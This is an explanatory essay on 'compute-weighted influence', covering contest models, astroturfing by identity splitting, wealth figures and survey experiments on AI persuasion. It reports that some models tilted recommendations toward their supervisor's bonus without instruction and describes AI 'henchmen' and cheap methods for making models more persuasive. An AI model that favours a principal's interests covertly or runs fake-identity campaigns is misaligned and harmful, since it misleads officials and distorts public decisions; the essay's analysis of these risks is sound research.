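# Compute-weighted influence: whether spending on AI agents can outweigh the number of people who hold a view

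## What it means for influence to follow spending on AI agents

Compute-weighted influence is influence over public opinion, official decisions or moral debate in proportion to the AI computing that a person or organisation pays for. It contrasts with head-weighted influence, which is in proportion to the number of people who hold a view. Money has always bought some influence, through advertising, lobbyists and hired staff. AI agents are AI systems that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. They raise again the question of whether spending can outweigh numbers of people, because one buyer can run thousands of agents at once, and each can argue, write letters, file objections or negotiate.

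The number of agents is a poor measure of what each side brings to a contest, and the computing each side uses is a better one. Suppose a town council is considering a ban on lorry deliveries at night. A hundred thousand residents favour the ban, and each has one AI assistant. One logistics company opposes it and runs five thousand agents on the matter. The residents' side has far more people and twenty times as many agents, but the residents' assistants are busy with other tasks, such as recipes and tax forms, for most of the day. If each assistant gives the ban one minute, the residents' side uses about 1,700 hours of agent time. The company's agents, running without a break, match that in twenty minutes.

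### Principals, obedience and parity

An agent's principal is the person or organisation whose instructions it carries out. Here the company is the principal of five thousand agents and each resident is the principal of one. An obedient agent carries out its principal's lawful instructions without judging the cause they serve. It would refuse to forge a signature, but it would write ten thousand letters against the delivery ban if told to. This idea has a precedent in the law on human agents. *Law-Following AI*, a law article on how to design AI agents, explains that a human agent has a general duty to obey the principal, but only when the instructions are lawful.

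Real agents may fall short of this. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that for-profit companies build most of them, and that such agents do not by default show the "single-minded loyalty" that the law expects of a human agent, at least not towards their users. A resident whose assistant comes from a firm with a stake in night deliveries may get less help than a loyal assistant would give.

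Influence here means how much a side's efforts change what people believe, what officials decide or what others agree to, compared with what would have happened without those efforts. A side's influence share is its fraction of all sides' total influence. Ten million letters that nobody reads have no influence, so the number of messages a side sends does not measure its influence.

Influence is also separate from voting power. If the ban goes to a referendum, the company's agents cast no votes, but they can still affect whether the referendum happens, how the question is worded, and what residents think when they vote. Most local rules are decided without a referendum, by a few councillors who read the submissions they receive.

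Parity means that each person has one comparable assistant and no one gains by running more. The town already meets the first condition, but the second is much harder to meet. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) describes a discussion in which an AI representative speaks for each participant. This is a small working model of parity, because no participant can get a second representative by paying for one. Each representative is instructed to present its participant's perspective rather than its own, never to attribute to them a view they did not express, and not to accept or reject proposals on their behalf.

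### Three routes to influence

The company's agents could work on the outcome in three ways, and researchers need different instruments to measure each.

AI agents could change minds by talking with residents or councillors, giving reasons and answering objections. Their influence would then depend on how good the argument is and how many people hear it. Extra agents help by holding more conversations at once. The argument can persuade a listener who doesn't believe that anyone else agrees with it.

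A company could use AI agents to make itself look like many separate people. This is a form of astroturfing, an organised campaign made to look like spontaneous public support. Its basic technique is identity splitting, in which one principal poses as many participants (computer scientists call this a Sybil attack). Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn that a single adversary could run thousands of AI personas with persistent identities and varied tone, creating an illusion of majority agreement. The illusion works because people adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to think. A councillor can learn something about a neighbourhood from a hundred neighbours' letters, but only what one company wants from a hundred letters sent by that company.

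Or the agents could act for the company by bargaining with the council's lawyers, filing records requests and appeals before every deadline, and filtering incoming messages so that managers see only the ones that matter. This can work without changing anyone's mind or deceiving anyone. A small planning office that must answer three hundred separate, competent objections may prefer to settle. Residents' assistants can also act defensively for them by screening out the company's messages.

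Findings about one route of influence don't transfer well to another. An experiment showing that a chatbot can shift opinions doesn't show whether officials discount letters they suspect were all written by one author. The routes also need different remedies. A rule that each person may submit only one comment blocks identity splitting, but it doesn't affect an agent that talks openly to ten thousand residents in the company's own name.

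### Why the number of agents matters

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, first published October 2025, revised August 2026) gives the most developed account of unequal access to agents. It divides the inequality into three dimensions. Availability is whether a person can get and use an agent at all, given price, regulation, language and skill. Quality is how capable a single agent is, including its core intelligence, speed, reliability, access to tools, and disposition (an aggressive agent may do well in a negotiation but badly in customer service). Quantity is how many agents a principal can run.

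Everyone in the town is assumed to have an assistant, so availability is equal. Differences in quality might also narrow. Sharp and colleagues note that falling inference costs (the price of the computing used each time a model produces output) can make core intelligence cheaper, and that a "good-enough" tier may serve for most everyday uses. Cheaper computing doesn't tend to even out quantity, because when a resident can afford a second agent, the company can afford five thousand more. Quantity is also the dimension on which the number of agents can differ from the number of people, since a resident with an excellent assistant is still one resident with one case to make.

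The number of agents and their capability can substitute for each other to some extent. Sharp and colleagues report that several limited agents may outperform one advanced agent, particularly when they differ in their models, instructions or tools. When the agents are much alike, their outputs overlap and returns may diminish sharply. These results come from studies of agents solving complex tasks. It is an open question whether they hold for a political contest, where agents must persuade people who may be tired of hearing from them. Sharp and colleagues say that scaled delegation remains "largely unmeasured".

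Sharp and colleagues' central claim is that running many agents in parallel differs in kind from using a better tool, and is more like directing a distributed workforce. A better word processor helps a lobbyist write a better letter, whereas five thousand agents can read every councillor's voting record, draft a separate approach to each, follow up all of them on the same afternoon and deal with the replies. The comparison with a workforce seems right as a description of output, and it explains why guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of access to agents would not produce parity. Sharp and colleagues discuss such a guarantee as "universal basic agency", an entitlement to agents good enough to be useful, which would hold "even if others can deploy more powerful or more numerous systems".

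### Workers who cannot resign

The comparison does not hold for the workers. A human campaign on the scale of the company's would need writers, canvassers, clerks and researchers, any of whom could refuse the work, talk to a newspaper or resign. Anthropic explains why this mattered in the constitution that sets out how its Claude models should behave. People who tried to seize or entrench power illegitimately "have needed the cooperation of many people", including soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens, and that need acted as a "natural check". Advanced AI could remove the check by doing the work those people did.

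*Law-Following AI* reaches the same conclusion from constitutional law. It counts a "diverse and imperfectly loyal human workforce" as a significant safeguard against tyranny, and argues that "AI henchmen" would weaken this safeguard. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) defines henchmen as agents trained to be loyal to their principals with no built-in constraint to follow the law. Unlike human subordinates, AI agents don't have to fear prison.

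Both arguments concern coups and lawless government, so they need some care when applied to a delivery ban. Lawyers and advertising copywriters routinely work for clients whose causes they do not share, so the need for human workers was probably never a strong check on ordinary, open lobbying, except that people cost money. It was a stronger check on campaigns that depended on hiding who was behind them. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) describes how operatives linked to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian influence organisation, hired freelance journalists who did not know whom they were working for. The operation came to light when the journalists looked into the outlets that had hired them. A language model removes the need to "hire real people".

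The same work calculates when the switch pays. A human author costs the hourly wage divided by the number of posts the author writes in an hour. If a model drafts the posts and a person only checks them, and a fraction *p* of the drafts is usable, then the person must read 1/*p* drafts for each post that goes out. Leaving aside the small cost of running the model, the model is cheaper whenever

checking speed ÷ writing speed > 1/*p*.

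If one draft in five is usable, checking drafts yields more usable text than writing them as long as a person reads more than five times as fast as they write, which is not difficult. The formula also shows how many people must knowingly take part in the campaign. If nine drafts in ten are usable and checking is ten times as fast as writing, one checker replaces nine writers. Agents that need little supervision replace most of the checkers as well.

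Besides obeying their boss, some models may favour the boss's interests without being told to. So and Imas (2026), in *Loyalty Capture*, asked eight models whether a fictional company should cut an investment, and changed only whom the model reported to. All the models were told to be objective. When the chief executive's bonus depended on the cut, models reporting to the chief executive recommended cuts 8.1 percentage points deeper, compared with 4.3 points for models reporting to an outside auditor. The difference is small and of borderline statistical significance, three of the eight models showed no significant shift when reporting to the chief executive, and the models tested are now old. In a follow-up with four of the models, though, the shift was 12.2 points when the bonus went to the model's own supervisor and 4.2 when it went to another executive.

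### Agents that refuse and providers that forbid

The check need not vanish altogether, because AI agents can also refuse. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) observes that designers can give AI systems ethical guidelines that permit or require them to refuse some commands. Anthropic, for example, asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that a power grab requires, and to refuse even if the request comes from Anthropic. But Anthropic also accepts that normal political life involves seeking advantage in many ways, and it tells Claude to look at whether the process is fair, accountable and open. Letters from five thousand fake residents would fail that test, but honest letters in the company's own name would presumably pass, however many there were. In any case, *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) found that five leading models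 refused only 1% to 10% of one-sided political requests.

Employees can each decide whether to refuse an instruction, whereas copies of one AI model tend to respond alike because their developer largely settled the response during training. Whatever check refusal still provides therefore depends on a handful of AI companies rather than on a whole workforce.

Those companies also set terms of use. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibit lobbying and political campaigning, and define campaigning as scaled messaging for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* forbids using agents to spam government services, manipulate online polls or automate influence operations. Anthropic also once had a broad ban on lobbying and campaign content but reconsidered it in its *Usage Policy Update*, so such limits can change. The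 terms bind only principals who rent the companies' models. Anyone can download an openly released model and run it where its makers cannot monitor the output.

The law is less useful for limiting this kind of influence than for dealing with henchmen. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think prosecution and civil suits can probably restrain private principals whose agents break the law, but courts have nothing to punish when the agents obey it.

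### What would count as evidence

Under the compute-weighted hypothesis, the company's share of influence rises in step with the computing it buys, however few people agree with it. Under the head-weighted hypothesis, its share follows the number of people on each side, and extra agents add little. A clean test varies either the computing or the number of people and holds the other constant. The observations that would distinguish the hypotheses depend on the route the influence takes.

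| Route | Favours compute-weighted influence | Favours head-weighted influence |
|---|---|---|
| Changing minds | Doubling the agents, with the same backers, keeps shifting opinion by a similar amount | Opinion stops moving once people have heard the case |
| Appearing to be many | Officials and bystanders respond to the volume of messages | They discount messages that share one source, or count only verified people |
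| Acting for someone | The side with more agents gets better terms from opponents who have one each | One competent assistant is enough to hold its own |

A simple correlation between spending on agents and influence would not show that the spending caused the influence, because popular causes also tend to raise more money. Influence might also depend on neither spending on agents nor the number of people who hold a view. It might depend instead on trusted messengers, or on money spent getting a message seen rather than on the computing used to write it.

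Some campaigns are hard to classify as either many people holding a view or one buyer spending money. Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026), in *Puppets or partners?*, use the term "cyborg propaganda" for campaigns in which a central hub sends AI-written messages, each in a different personal style, to real, verified people who post them as their own. If the logistics company did this with five thousand willing customers, the posts would come from five thousand citizens, but a single buyer would have paid for all the computing. Kunst and colleagues consider a hopeful reading, in which ordinary people are "unionizing influence" against elites who already have such machinery, and a bleak one, in which they have become proxies following a hidden author's directive. Head-weighted influence counts the people who hold a view, so which reading applies depends on whether the five thousand wanted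 night deliveries before the app asked them to post.

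## Formal models of spending, numbers and influence

Economists have a standard formula for contests in which spending improves a participant's chances without settling the result. It contains one number, the returns exponent *r*, and changing that number covers the whole range from head-weighted to compute-weighted influence. A participant who spends *x* gets

influence share = *x*^*r* ÷ (the sum of *x*^*r* over all participants).

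A participant is anyone who enters under a separate name, so in the dispute over night deliveries each resident is one participant and the logistics company is another.

Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, a survey of the field, credits this formula to the economist Gordon Tullock in 1980. It came from the study of lobbying and "rent-seeking", which means spending money to win a favour such as a monopoly rather than to produce anything. The share can be read as either a participant's chance of winning the whole prize or the fraction of the prize the participant gets. A share of 30% for the company could mean a 30% chance of defeating the ban, or a compromise that lets the lorries in on three nights out of ten.

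At *r* = 0, every participant counts equally whatever they spend, which is head-weighted influence. At *r* = 1, a participant's share of influence equals their share of spending, which is compute-weighted influence if the money is spent on computing. Each further dollar adds less than the one before when *r* is between 0 and 1, and more when *r* is above 1. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls exponents below 1 "poor-rewarding" and exponents above 1 "rich-rewarding".

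An invented example shows how much the result depends on *r*. Suppose 100,000 residents of the town each spend $20 a month on agents that work for the ban, and the company spends the same total, $2 million a month, on agents that work against it.

- With *r* = 1, the company has 50% of the influence.
- With *r* = 1.5, the company's spending counts for about 2.8 billion and all the residents' spending together for about 8.9 million, so the company has 99.7%.
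- With *r* = 0.5, the company's spending counts for about 1,400 and the residents' for about 447,000, so the company has 0.3%.

When the totals are equal, the company's influence divided by the residents' is *N*^(*r* − 1), where *N* is the number of residents. Because *N* is large, small changes in *r* have large effects. The company has 24% of the combined influence at *r* = 0.9 and 76% at *r* = 1.1. Survey experiments can measure how persuasion grows with computing, but an error of 0.1 in the estimate of *r* would leave it unclear which side had more influence.

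### Grounds for the formula

One argument for the formula is a proof by Stergios Skaperdas, reported by Corchón, that it is the only one that meets a short list of general conditions on a contest. Most of the conditions are mild: anyone who spends something has some chance of winning, spending more helps the spender and hurts rivals, and the participants' names make no difference.

Two of the conditions are easier to doubt. One is "consistency", which requires the remaining participants' chances to keep the same proportions to each other when one participant drops out. Corchón gives a counterexample from a league of three football teams, in which removing the third team raises the first team's chance of the title from a half to certainty. Consistency could also fail in the town, because a cyclists' group that wants quiet streets too might take attention mainly from the residents, whose arguments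 resemble its own, and hardly any from the company.

The other condition is that multiplying everyone's spending by the same number leaves all the shares unchanged. This is clearly right if the only change is from dollars to cents, but less clear if everyone really does ten times as much, since readers get tired.

Skaperdas and Vaidya (2009), in *Persuasion as a Contest*, start instead from the audience, which they model as a court hearing a plaintiff and a defendant. Each side spends money to gather evidence. The court compares the strength of the two bodies of evidence, revises its initial belief by Bayes' rule (the probability rule for updating a belief on new evidence), and decides. Neither side knows exactly how the court leans at the start, so neither can be sure of winning. Under some further assumptions, their chances of winning follow a formula of Tullock's type.

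In this derivation, the truth and the court's bias also affect the result. Each side's *x*^*r* can be multiplied by a weight for how convincing its case is per dollar. A better case gives the residents real protection when returns are proportional, but almost none when they are strongly increasing. If the company's case is half as convincing as the residents', its share falls from 50% to 33% at *r* = 1, but only from 99.7% to 99.4% at *r* = 1.5.

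The derivation also assumes that the audience judges the evidence without asking who produced it. Skaperdas and Vaidya think judges and juries come closest to this. They also consider it a reasonable approximation for other audiences, because psychologists find that people respond to the evidence they see without working out the motives of everyone who might have produced it. That is a large assumption for a contest between agents, since councillors may discount letters they know came from one company.

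*Inside the West Wing* (2022), which models lobbying as a contest between a government and an interest group, derives the formula in a similar way. An unbiased decision-maker picks whichever option the evidence seems to support, and the formula depends on how effort turns into evidence. If evidence grows in direct proportion to effort, the formula uses the difference between the two sides' efforts instead of their ratio. Hirshleifer pointed out in 1989 that Tullock's formula is one of two basic types, and that the other, based on differences, gives significantly different results.

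The choice between ratio and difference formulas matters if agents get cheaper. If everyone does ten times as much, the ratios between the sides stay the same but the differences grow tenfold. Under a difference formula, a general fall in prices would therefore help whichever side was already doing more.

### Splitting one buyer into many

At *r* = 0.5 the company's $2 million has almost no effect because it enters the contest as one participant. The company can get around this by identity splitting, which means dividing the money among invented residents. If it invents 100,000 residents with $20 each, they count for exactly as much as the real ones and the company is back at 50%. With a million invented residents at $2 each, it has 76%.

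| Returns exponent | Company enters once | As 100,000 identities | As a million identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 50% | 76% |
| 0.9 | 24% | 50% | 56% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.1 | 76% | 50% | 44% |
| 1.5 | 99.7% | 50% | 24% |

Splitting a budget equally among *m* identities multiplies its influence by *m*^(1 − *r*). When *r* is below 1, this factor grows with *m*, so diminishing returns protect larger groups from larger budgets only where nobody can pose as several people. Lowering *r* appears to strengthen that protection, but it also increases the gain from splitting. Voting and funding schemes that take the square root of each participant's contribution have this weakness because the square root is what creates their diminishing returns.

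When *r* is above 1, the company does worse if it splits its spending, while the residents do better if they pool theirs. If all 100,000 residents paid into one association, its $2 million would match the company's, and their share at *r* = 1.5 would rise from 0.3% to 50%. However, somebody has to organise the association, and the residents have to trust it with their money.

Computer scientists have studied the same trade-off in Bitcoin, a digital currency that pays "miners" for computing work without knowing who they are. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019) asked which ways of dividing a reward give miners no reason to pose as several people or to merge. Miners gain by splitting if shares are proportional to the square root of computing power (*r* = 0.5), and by merging if shares are proportional to its square (*r* = 2). Chen and colleagues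 proved that if the rule pays out the whole reward and ignores names, and miners care only about their average earnings, only shares proportional to computing power itself remove both incentives. Leshno and Strack (2020), in *Bitcoin*, derived the same rule from three similar conditions.

A rule applied without knowing who is behind each identity can resist splitting only if *r* is at least 1, and at *r* = 1 influence already follows money. To make influence depend more on the number of people, those who run a consultation or a vote need some way to tell one person from another.

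Entering under several names can increase a participant's winnings even in contests whose rules involve no square roots. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (Zanolini and Le, 2026) studies open competitions in which anyone, including an operator running AI agents, can submit improvements to a shared problem under as many names as they like. It replays the record of one such competition under its published prize schedule. A solver who would have won $6,000 for first place could have won $9,600 by submitting the same work under two names, because the second name would have taken second prize. The replay does not show that anybody did this. Where scores are exact, the paper proposes paying for the progress each step adds, so that a second name earns nothing extra. A council has no exact score for arguments, so it could not apply this remedy to them.

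In practice, an invented resident's account needs a phone number, a history and perhaps a plausible address, which the calculations so far have treated as free. Suppose instead that each identity costs a fixed amount to create and *r* = 0.5. The company then does best by spending half its budget on creating identities and half on running them. If an identity costs $1, the company creates a million and gets 69% of the influence. At $20 it gets 33%, at $100 it gets 18%, and at $1,000 it gets 7%. Making identities more expensive to fake therefore reduces the company's influence even if it never stops the faking altogether. Cheap AI writing weakens this defence mainly by making fake people easier to keep up, since a personal history consists partly of text.

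### Cheaper agents when everyone can buy them

Under Tullock's formula, a fall in the price of agents doesn't change either side's chance of winning if all effort is bought and everyone pays the same price. If agents become fifty times cheaper, each side's money buys fifty times as much effort, and its share of the total stays the same. But many people contribute time to politics, and cheaper agents don't give them more time, so a fall in price can shift influence toward the side that relies more on money.

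Suppose the residents have no money for the campaign but each gives two hours of free time, for a total of 200,000 hours. The company hires staff at $50 an hour, so its $2 million buys 40,000 hours. If an hour counts the same whoever works it, and *r* = 1, the company has 17% of the influence. Now suppose anyone can buy an hour's work from an agent for $1, and each resident spends $20 on agents as well as giving two hours. The residents' side then has 2.2 million hours and the company has 2 million, so the company's share rises to 48%.

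Two things changed in that comparison, because the residents also began to spend. The following formula separates them. If the company spends *M*, the residents spend *S* and give *H* free hours, and a bought hour costs *p*, then

company's share = *M* ÷ (*M* + *S* + *pH*).

The term *pH* is what it would cost to buy the residents' free time. That cost is $10 million at $50 an hour, which is five times the company's budget, but only $200,000 at $1 an hour.

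| Price of a bought hour | Residents give time only | Residents give time and $20 each |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 17% | 14% |
| $10 | 50% | 33% |
| $1 | 91% | 48% |

As the price falls, the shares shift from free hours to money. A campaign with volunteers and no cash does worst, falling from a comfortable lead to near irrelevance even though it has lost none of its own resources. Even the residents who do pay reach only rough equality, and they need a hundred thousand contributors to do so.

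The result depends on treating an hour of a resident's time as equal to an hour of an agent's. If councillors gave a resident's hour ten times the weight of an agent's, the company's share in the last case would be 33% instead of 48%. Volunteers could also spend their two hours directing agents instead of writing letters, which would make their time more productive as agents improved.

Cheaper agents don't necessarily make campaigns cheaper either. Corchón calculates how much evenly matched contestants will spend when each wants to get the most for its money. If there are two sides and each pays *p* per hour, each buys *rV* ÷ 4*p* hours, where *V* is what winning is worth to it. Each therefore spends *rV* ÷ 4, whatever the hourly price. If the ban is worth $8 million to each side and *r* = 1, each spends $2 million. That buys 40,000 hours at $50 an hour, or 2 million hours at $1. Both sides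 put all of the saving into extra output, so neither gains an advantage.

That calculation treats the residents as a single body, which overstates what they would be likely to spend. An $8 million stake spread over 100,000 people is $80 each. At the spending levels in the example, the last dollar the company spends raises its expected return by about a dollar, while the last dollar a resident spends raises that resident's own expected return by about a thousandth of a cent. Residents who thought only of their own interests would pay nothing and hope that their neighbours paid. Assuming that each resident puts in $20 therefore already assumes a good deal of public spirit.

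Assuming equal prices also leaves out the companies that sell the agents. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) raises the possibility that leverage passes to whoever builds and controls the most capable systems when both sides of a contest can get them, even if users have equal access. In the contest formula, a supplier could change the weight on one side's effort without spending anything in the contest.

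### What proportional influence would mean at present levels of wealth

If influence shifts towards people with money, the distribution of wealth matters. The richest 0.001% of the world, just under 60,000 people, have an average of almost €1 billion each, according to Bloomberg's *World's Rich Own Triple The Wealth Of Poorest Half, Study Finds* (2025). The average in the poorer half is about €6,500. If everyone spent the same fraction of their wealth on agents and *r* were 1, one person in the top group would have as much influence as about 150,000 people in the poorer half. In a contest between the two whole groups, the top group would have about 75% of the influence.

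The pattern within countries is similar but less extreme. The World Inequality Lab finds that the top 1% hold more wealth than the bottom 90% combined in almost every region of the world. In the United States, the top 1% of households held 31.7% of household wealth in the third quarter of 2025, the highest share since records began in 1989 and roughly equal to that of the bottom 90%, according to CBS News. Their wealth was $55.0 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Net Worth Held by the Top 1%*, and the richest tenth of that group held $25.1 trillion of it, according to its *Net Worth Held by the Top 0.1%*.

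At *r* = 1, a contest between that top 1% and the bottom 90% would be about even, though the bottom 90% has ninety times as many people. If the members of each group were equally rich, the top 1% would have about 10% of the influence at *r* = 0.5 and about 90% at *r* = 1.5.

These figures are not forecasts. They overstate the influence of rich people, who mostly don't spend their fortunes on politics and are often on opposite sides when they do. They also understate it, because poorer households need nearly all their money to live on and could not spare the same fraction as a billionaire. Companies are a further complication, since a manager can direct a company's money towards a cause that many of the shareholders oppose.

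### When readers can take in only so much

Tullock's formula divides a fixed prize, and in many contests the prize is somebody's attention. Suppose a councillor has time to read 100 letters a week and picks them at random. In an ordinary week, residents send 900 letters and a company sends 100, so she reads about 90 from residents and 10 from the company. If the company uses AI agents to send 9,100 letters instead, she still reads 100, but about 91 are from the company and 9 from residents.

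She reads no more than before, and the company's extra letters have displaced 81 from other people. Once readers are at their limit, extra output mostly displaces other output. Below that limit, a council that receives 40 letters a week can read one more without skipping any of the others.

If the residents reply with agents of their own and both sides send ten times what they sent in the ordinary week, the councillor goes back to reading 90 letters from residents and 10 from the company. But the chance that she reads any particular letter has fallen from one in ten to one in a hundred. A resident who writes a single letter by hand is therefore much less likely to be read, because of her allies' extra letters as much as the company's.

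A larger share of the councillor's attention does not guarantee an equally large share of influence, because ninety-one letters that make the same argument may persuade her no more than five would. Much also depends on how she chooses what to read. If she picks letters at random, the side that sends more letters will tend to get more of her attention, but if she reads one letter from each confirmed resident, the side with more residents writing to her will.

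On most commercial platforms, a sender can pay to be seen, and the cost of that exposure limits how much the sender gains from cheaper writing. If it costs $1 to write a message and $9 to get a person to see it, a budget of $2 million reaches 200,000 people. If writing is free, the same budget reaches about 222,000. How much agents change a contest therefore depends heavily on the actual cost of exposure, which field experiments can measure.

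### Shaping the public for later decisions

In the contest formula, each side wants to win once. A principal that expects to face many decisions may want the public to be easy to move next time. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models what such a principal would do if it could pay to change opinion directly. In the model, a policy needs a majority and each person counts equally. Spending affects the outcome by changing what people think before they are counted.

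The simplest version has a single ruling elite and two possible policies. In each period the elite learns which policy it prefers, which can change at random as circumstances change. It then chooses how far to shift the share of the public that supports each policy. The elite gets the policy it prefers if at least half the public supports it, and the next period starts with public opinion where the elite left it. Shifting opinion costs money, and the cost rises faster than the size of the shift, so one shift of ten points costs more than two shifts of five. Kunievsky justifies this on the grounds that a small group is much easier to win over than society at large.

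Kunievsky proves that the elite either leaves opinion alone or moves it towards an even split. The elite benefits from an even split because it can then tip opinion either way at little cost if its own preference changes.

A two-period example shows how odd the consequences can be. Suppose getting its way is worth 1 unit to the elite in each period. Shifting public support by 20 points costs 1 unit, and the cost grows with the square of the distance. The elite is equally likely to prefer either policy in the next period, and it values that period at 90% of this one. If 60% of the public already supports the policy the elite wants now, the elite has its majority without spending anything. However, it still spends money to reduce that support to about 57%, because changing course later would then cost less.

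In Kunievsky's model, a single elite does nothing if support for a policy starts at 90%, because bringing so united a public within reach of the other policy would cost more than it was worth. If persuasion becomes ten times cheaper, the elite lowers support to about 78%. The elite wanted a more divided public all along, but creating one had been too expensive. Kunievsky expects AI to make persuasion cheaper.

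In the second version, two elites with opposite preferences take turns in power, and each can reshape opinion during its own turn. An evenly split public is now a risk for the departing elite, because its rival can win a majority just as cheaply. The departing elite may prefer to leave a majority just large enough that overturning it would cost the rival more than the rival would gain. Kunievsky calls such positions "semi-lock".

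With the original costs, the rival will pay for any shift smaller than 20 points, so semi-lock begins at 70% support. An elite that starts with 60% support pays to raise it to 70% if it faces a rival, but would lower it to 57% if it didn't.

The effect of cheaper persuasion is then harder to predict. If costs fall to two fifths of their original level, a majority is safe only once it reaches about 82%, so an elite that wants to lock in its policy must build a wider consensus. If they fall to a tenth, no majority is safe, because the rival would find it worthwhile to overturn even a unanimous public. In Kunievsky's simulations over many periods, public opinion then drifts towards an even split, since neither elite can shut the other out and a divided public is cheap to win back.

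These results depend on several assumptions. If the elite knew that its preferences would never change, it would have no use for insurance. If opinion drifted back between decisions, the shifts it paid for would not last. The assumption that larger shifts cost more per point is equally important, because at a constant cost per point the elite would gain nothing by acting early and would wait until it had to. The computing cost of agents probably grows roughly in proportion to the number of conversations they hold, so the rising cost per point would have to come from the audience, with the easily persuaded shifting first and the stubborn needing far more effort. This is plausible, but Kunievsky assumes it without measuring it.

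The word "polarization" also has a narrow meaning here, which is how evenly the public splits on a question with two answers. A town divided 50–50 over lorries counts as fully polarized even if its residents get on well. Kunievsky leaves out the harm done by hostility, which might deter an elite from dividing the public.

The public in the model is passive. Elites shift citizens' opinions, and only the elite in power has any influence. Citizens have no assistants that check claims, screen messages or argue back. If citizens had such help and it worked, shifting opinion would cost the elite more. In the version with a single elite, higher costs slow the move towards an even split.

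## Survey experiments on how persuasive AI is and what more computing adds

Most evidence on how well AI changes minds comes from one kind of survey experiment. Researchers recruit people online, ask how far they agree with a political statement, and assign them at random to two groups. The treatment group chats by text with a model that has instructions to win them over. The control group chats about something neutral, or not at all. Everyone then rates the statement again, and

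persuasive effect = average agreement in the treatment group − average agreement in the control group.

Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average at the start, so a later difference between them comes from the conversation. The result is an average, so an effect of 9 points on a 100-point scale could mean that everyone moved by 9 points or that one person in ten moved by 90.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three such experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes and moved people 9.4 points on average. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, moved people 41% more in conversation than with a 200-word message, and the larger GPT-4.5 moved them 52% more. A campaign can reuse a written message, but it has to pay for computing in every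 conversation.

### What a larger model adds

The largest model in these experiments took more than ten thousand times as much computing to train as the smallest. Across all the models, each tenfold increase in training compute was associated with 1.59 more points of persuasion, with an uncertainty range of 1.07 to 2.13. The increase was 1.83 points among open models that Hackenburg and colleagues had post-trained identically, but 0.32 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, among commercial models, which their makers had post-trained in different ways.

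Going from 9.4 points to about 11 with ten times the computing implies a returns exponent of roughly 0.07 in the contest formula. That is far below 1, but it describes only how much better a single conversation gets, and a buyer can also pay for more conversations.

Suppose the logistics company can afford 1,000 conversations, each of which moves a resident by 9.4 points. With ten times the money, it could talk to 10,000 residents and produce ten times as much total movement. The exponent for the number of conversations is therefore close to 1 until the company runs out of residents who will talk to it. If it instead spent the extra money on a model trained with ten times the computing, and that model cost ten times as much to run, it would produce only about 17% more movement. The company would do better to spend extra money on reaching more people, using a good model that is cheap to rent.

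### Cheaper ways to persuade

Post-training affected persuasiveness more than size did. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though both probably took about the same computing to train. On the fitted line, a hundredfold increase in training computing would add 3.19 points. The March version was also more persuasive than Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which used about twelve times as much training computing by estimate.

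Hackenburg and colleagues tried several other ways of making models more persuasive.

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training computing | 1.6 |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.5 |
| Choosing among drafts with a reward model, open models | 2.3 |
| Choosing among drafts with a reward model, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Training open models to copy successful conversations | 0.3 (could be zero) |
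| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personalising the argument to the listener | 0.4 |

Personalisation has caused more public worry than any other technique, but no version tested added more than 1 point to the persuasive effect. The experiments gave models the listener's starting opinion and reasons, and some versions also used age, gender and party.

A reward model scores another model's draft replies. This one was trained on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would persuade a listener most. At each turn the persuading model wrote at least twelve possible replies, and the listener saw only the one with the highest score. The method raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. In an announcement from the University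 of Oxford (2025), Hackenburg emphasised that small, widely available models could match "massive, proprietary AI systems".

The small model on the laptop still depended on a large commercial one, because the reward model that chose its replies was a version of GPT-4o. Somebody also had to pay for the conversations used to train the reward model. At £12 an hour, the approximate rate in the group's later experiments, 56,283 conversations of nine minutes each would cost about £100,000. A logistics company could raise that sum much more easily than a residents' association could.

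If somebody published a trained reward model, the association could use it without paying for the data. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body involved in the research, has a policy of withholding transcripts from outsiders, partly because they could use transcripts labelled with their persuasive effects to train persuasion models.

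Other training methods may also help small models. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by rewarding success, and obtained significant gains even in small models. They drew their training environments from records of people persuading each other. Cheap methods like these narrow the gap between rich and poor persuaders, since a buyer who cannot afford the largest model loses little by using a smaller one.

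AI agents can also use computing to reason before they respond. *Reasoning or Rambling* (2025) reports that reasoning step by step made AI agents both more persuasive to other agents and harder to persuade. If assistants that advise people gained the same resistance, some of the extra computing on each side would cancel out. The experiments tested only agents persuading other agents, so they don't show how a human listener would respond.

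### Advertisements and expert persuaders

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared models with campaign advertisements. They tested seven models on 19,145 participants in two experiments, in August and November 2025. In August, some participants watched a 30- to 60-second video in which a human advocate argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Others chatted with a model that argued for the same policy. The video raised the share of supporters by 13.5 percentage points, and the models by an average of 20.3 points.

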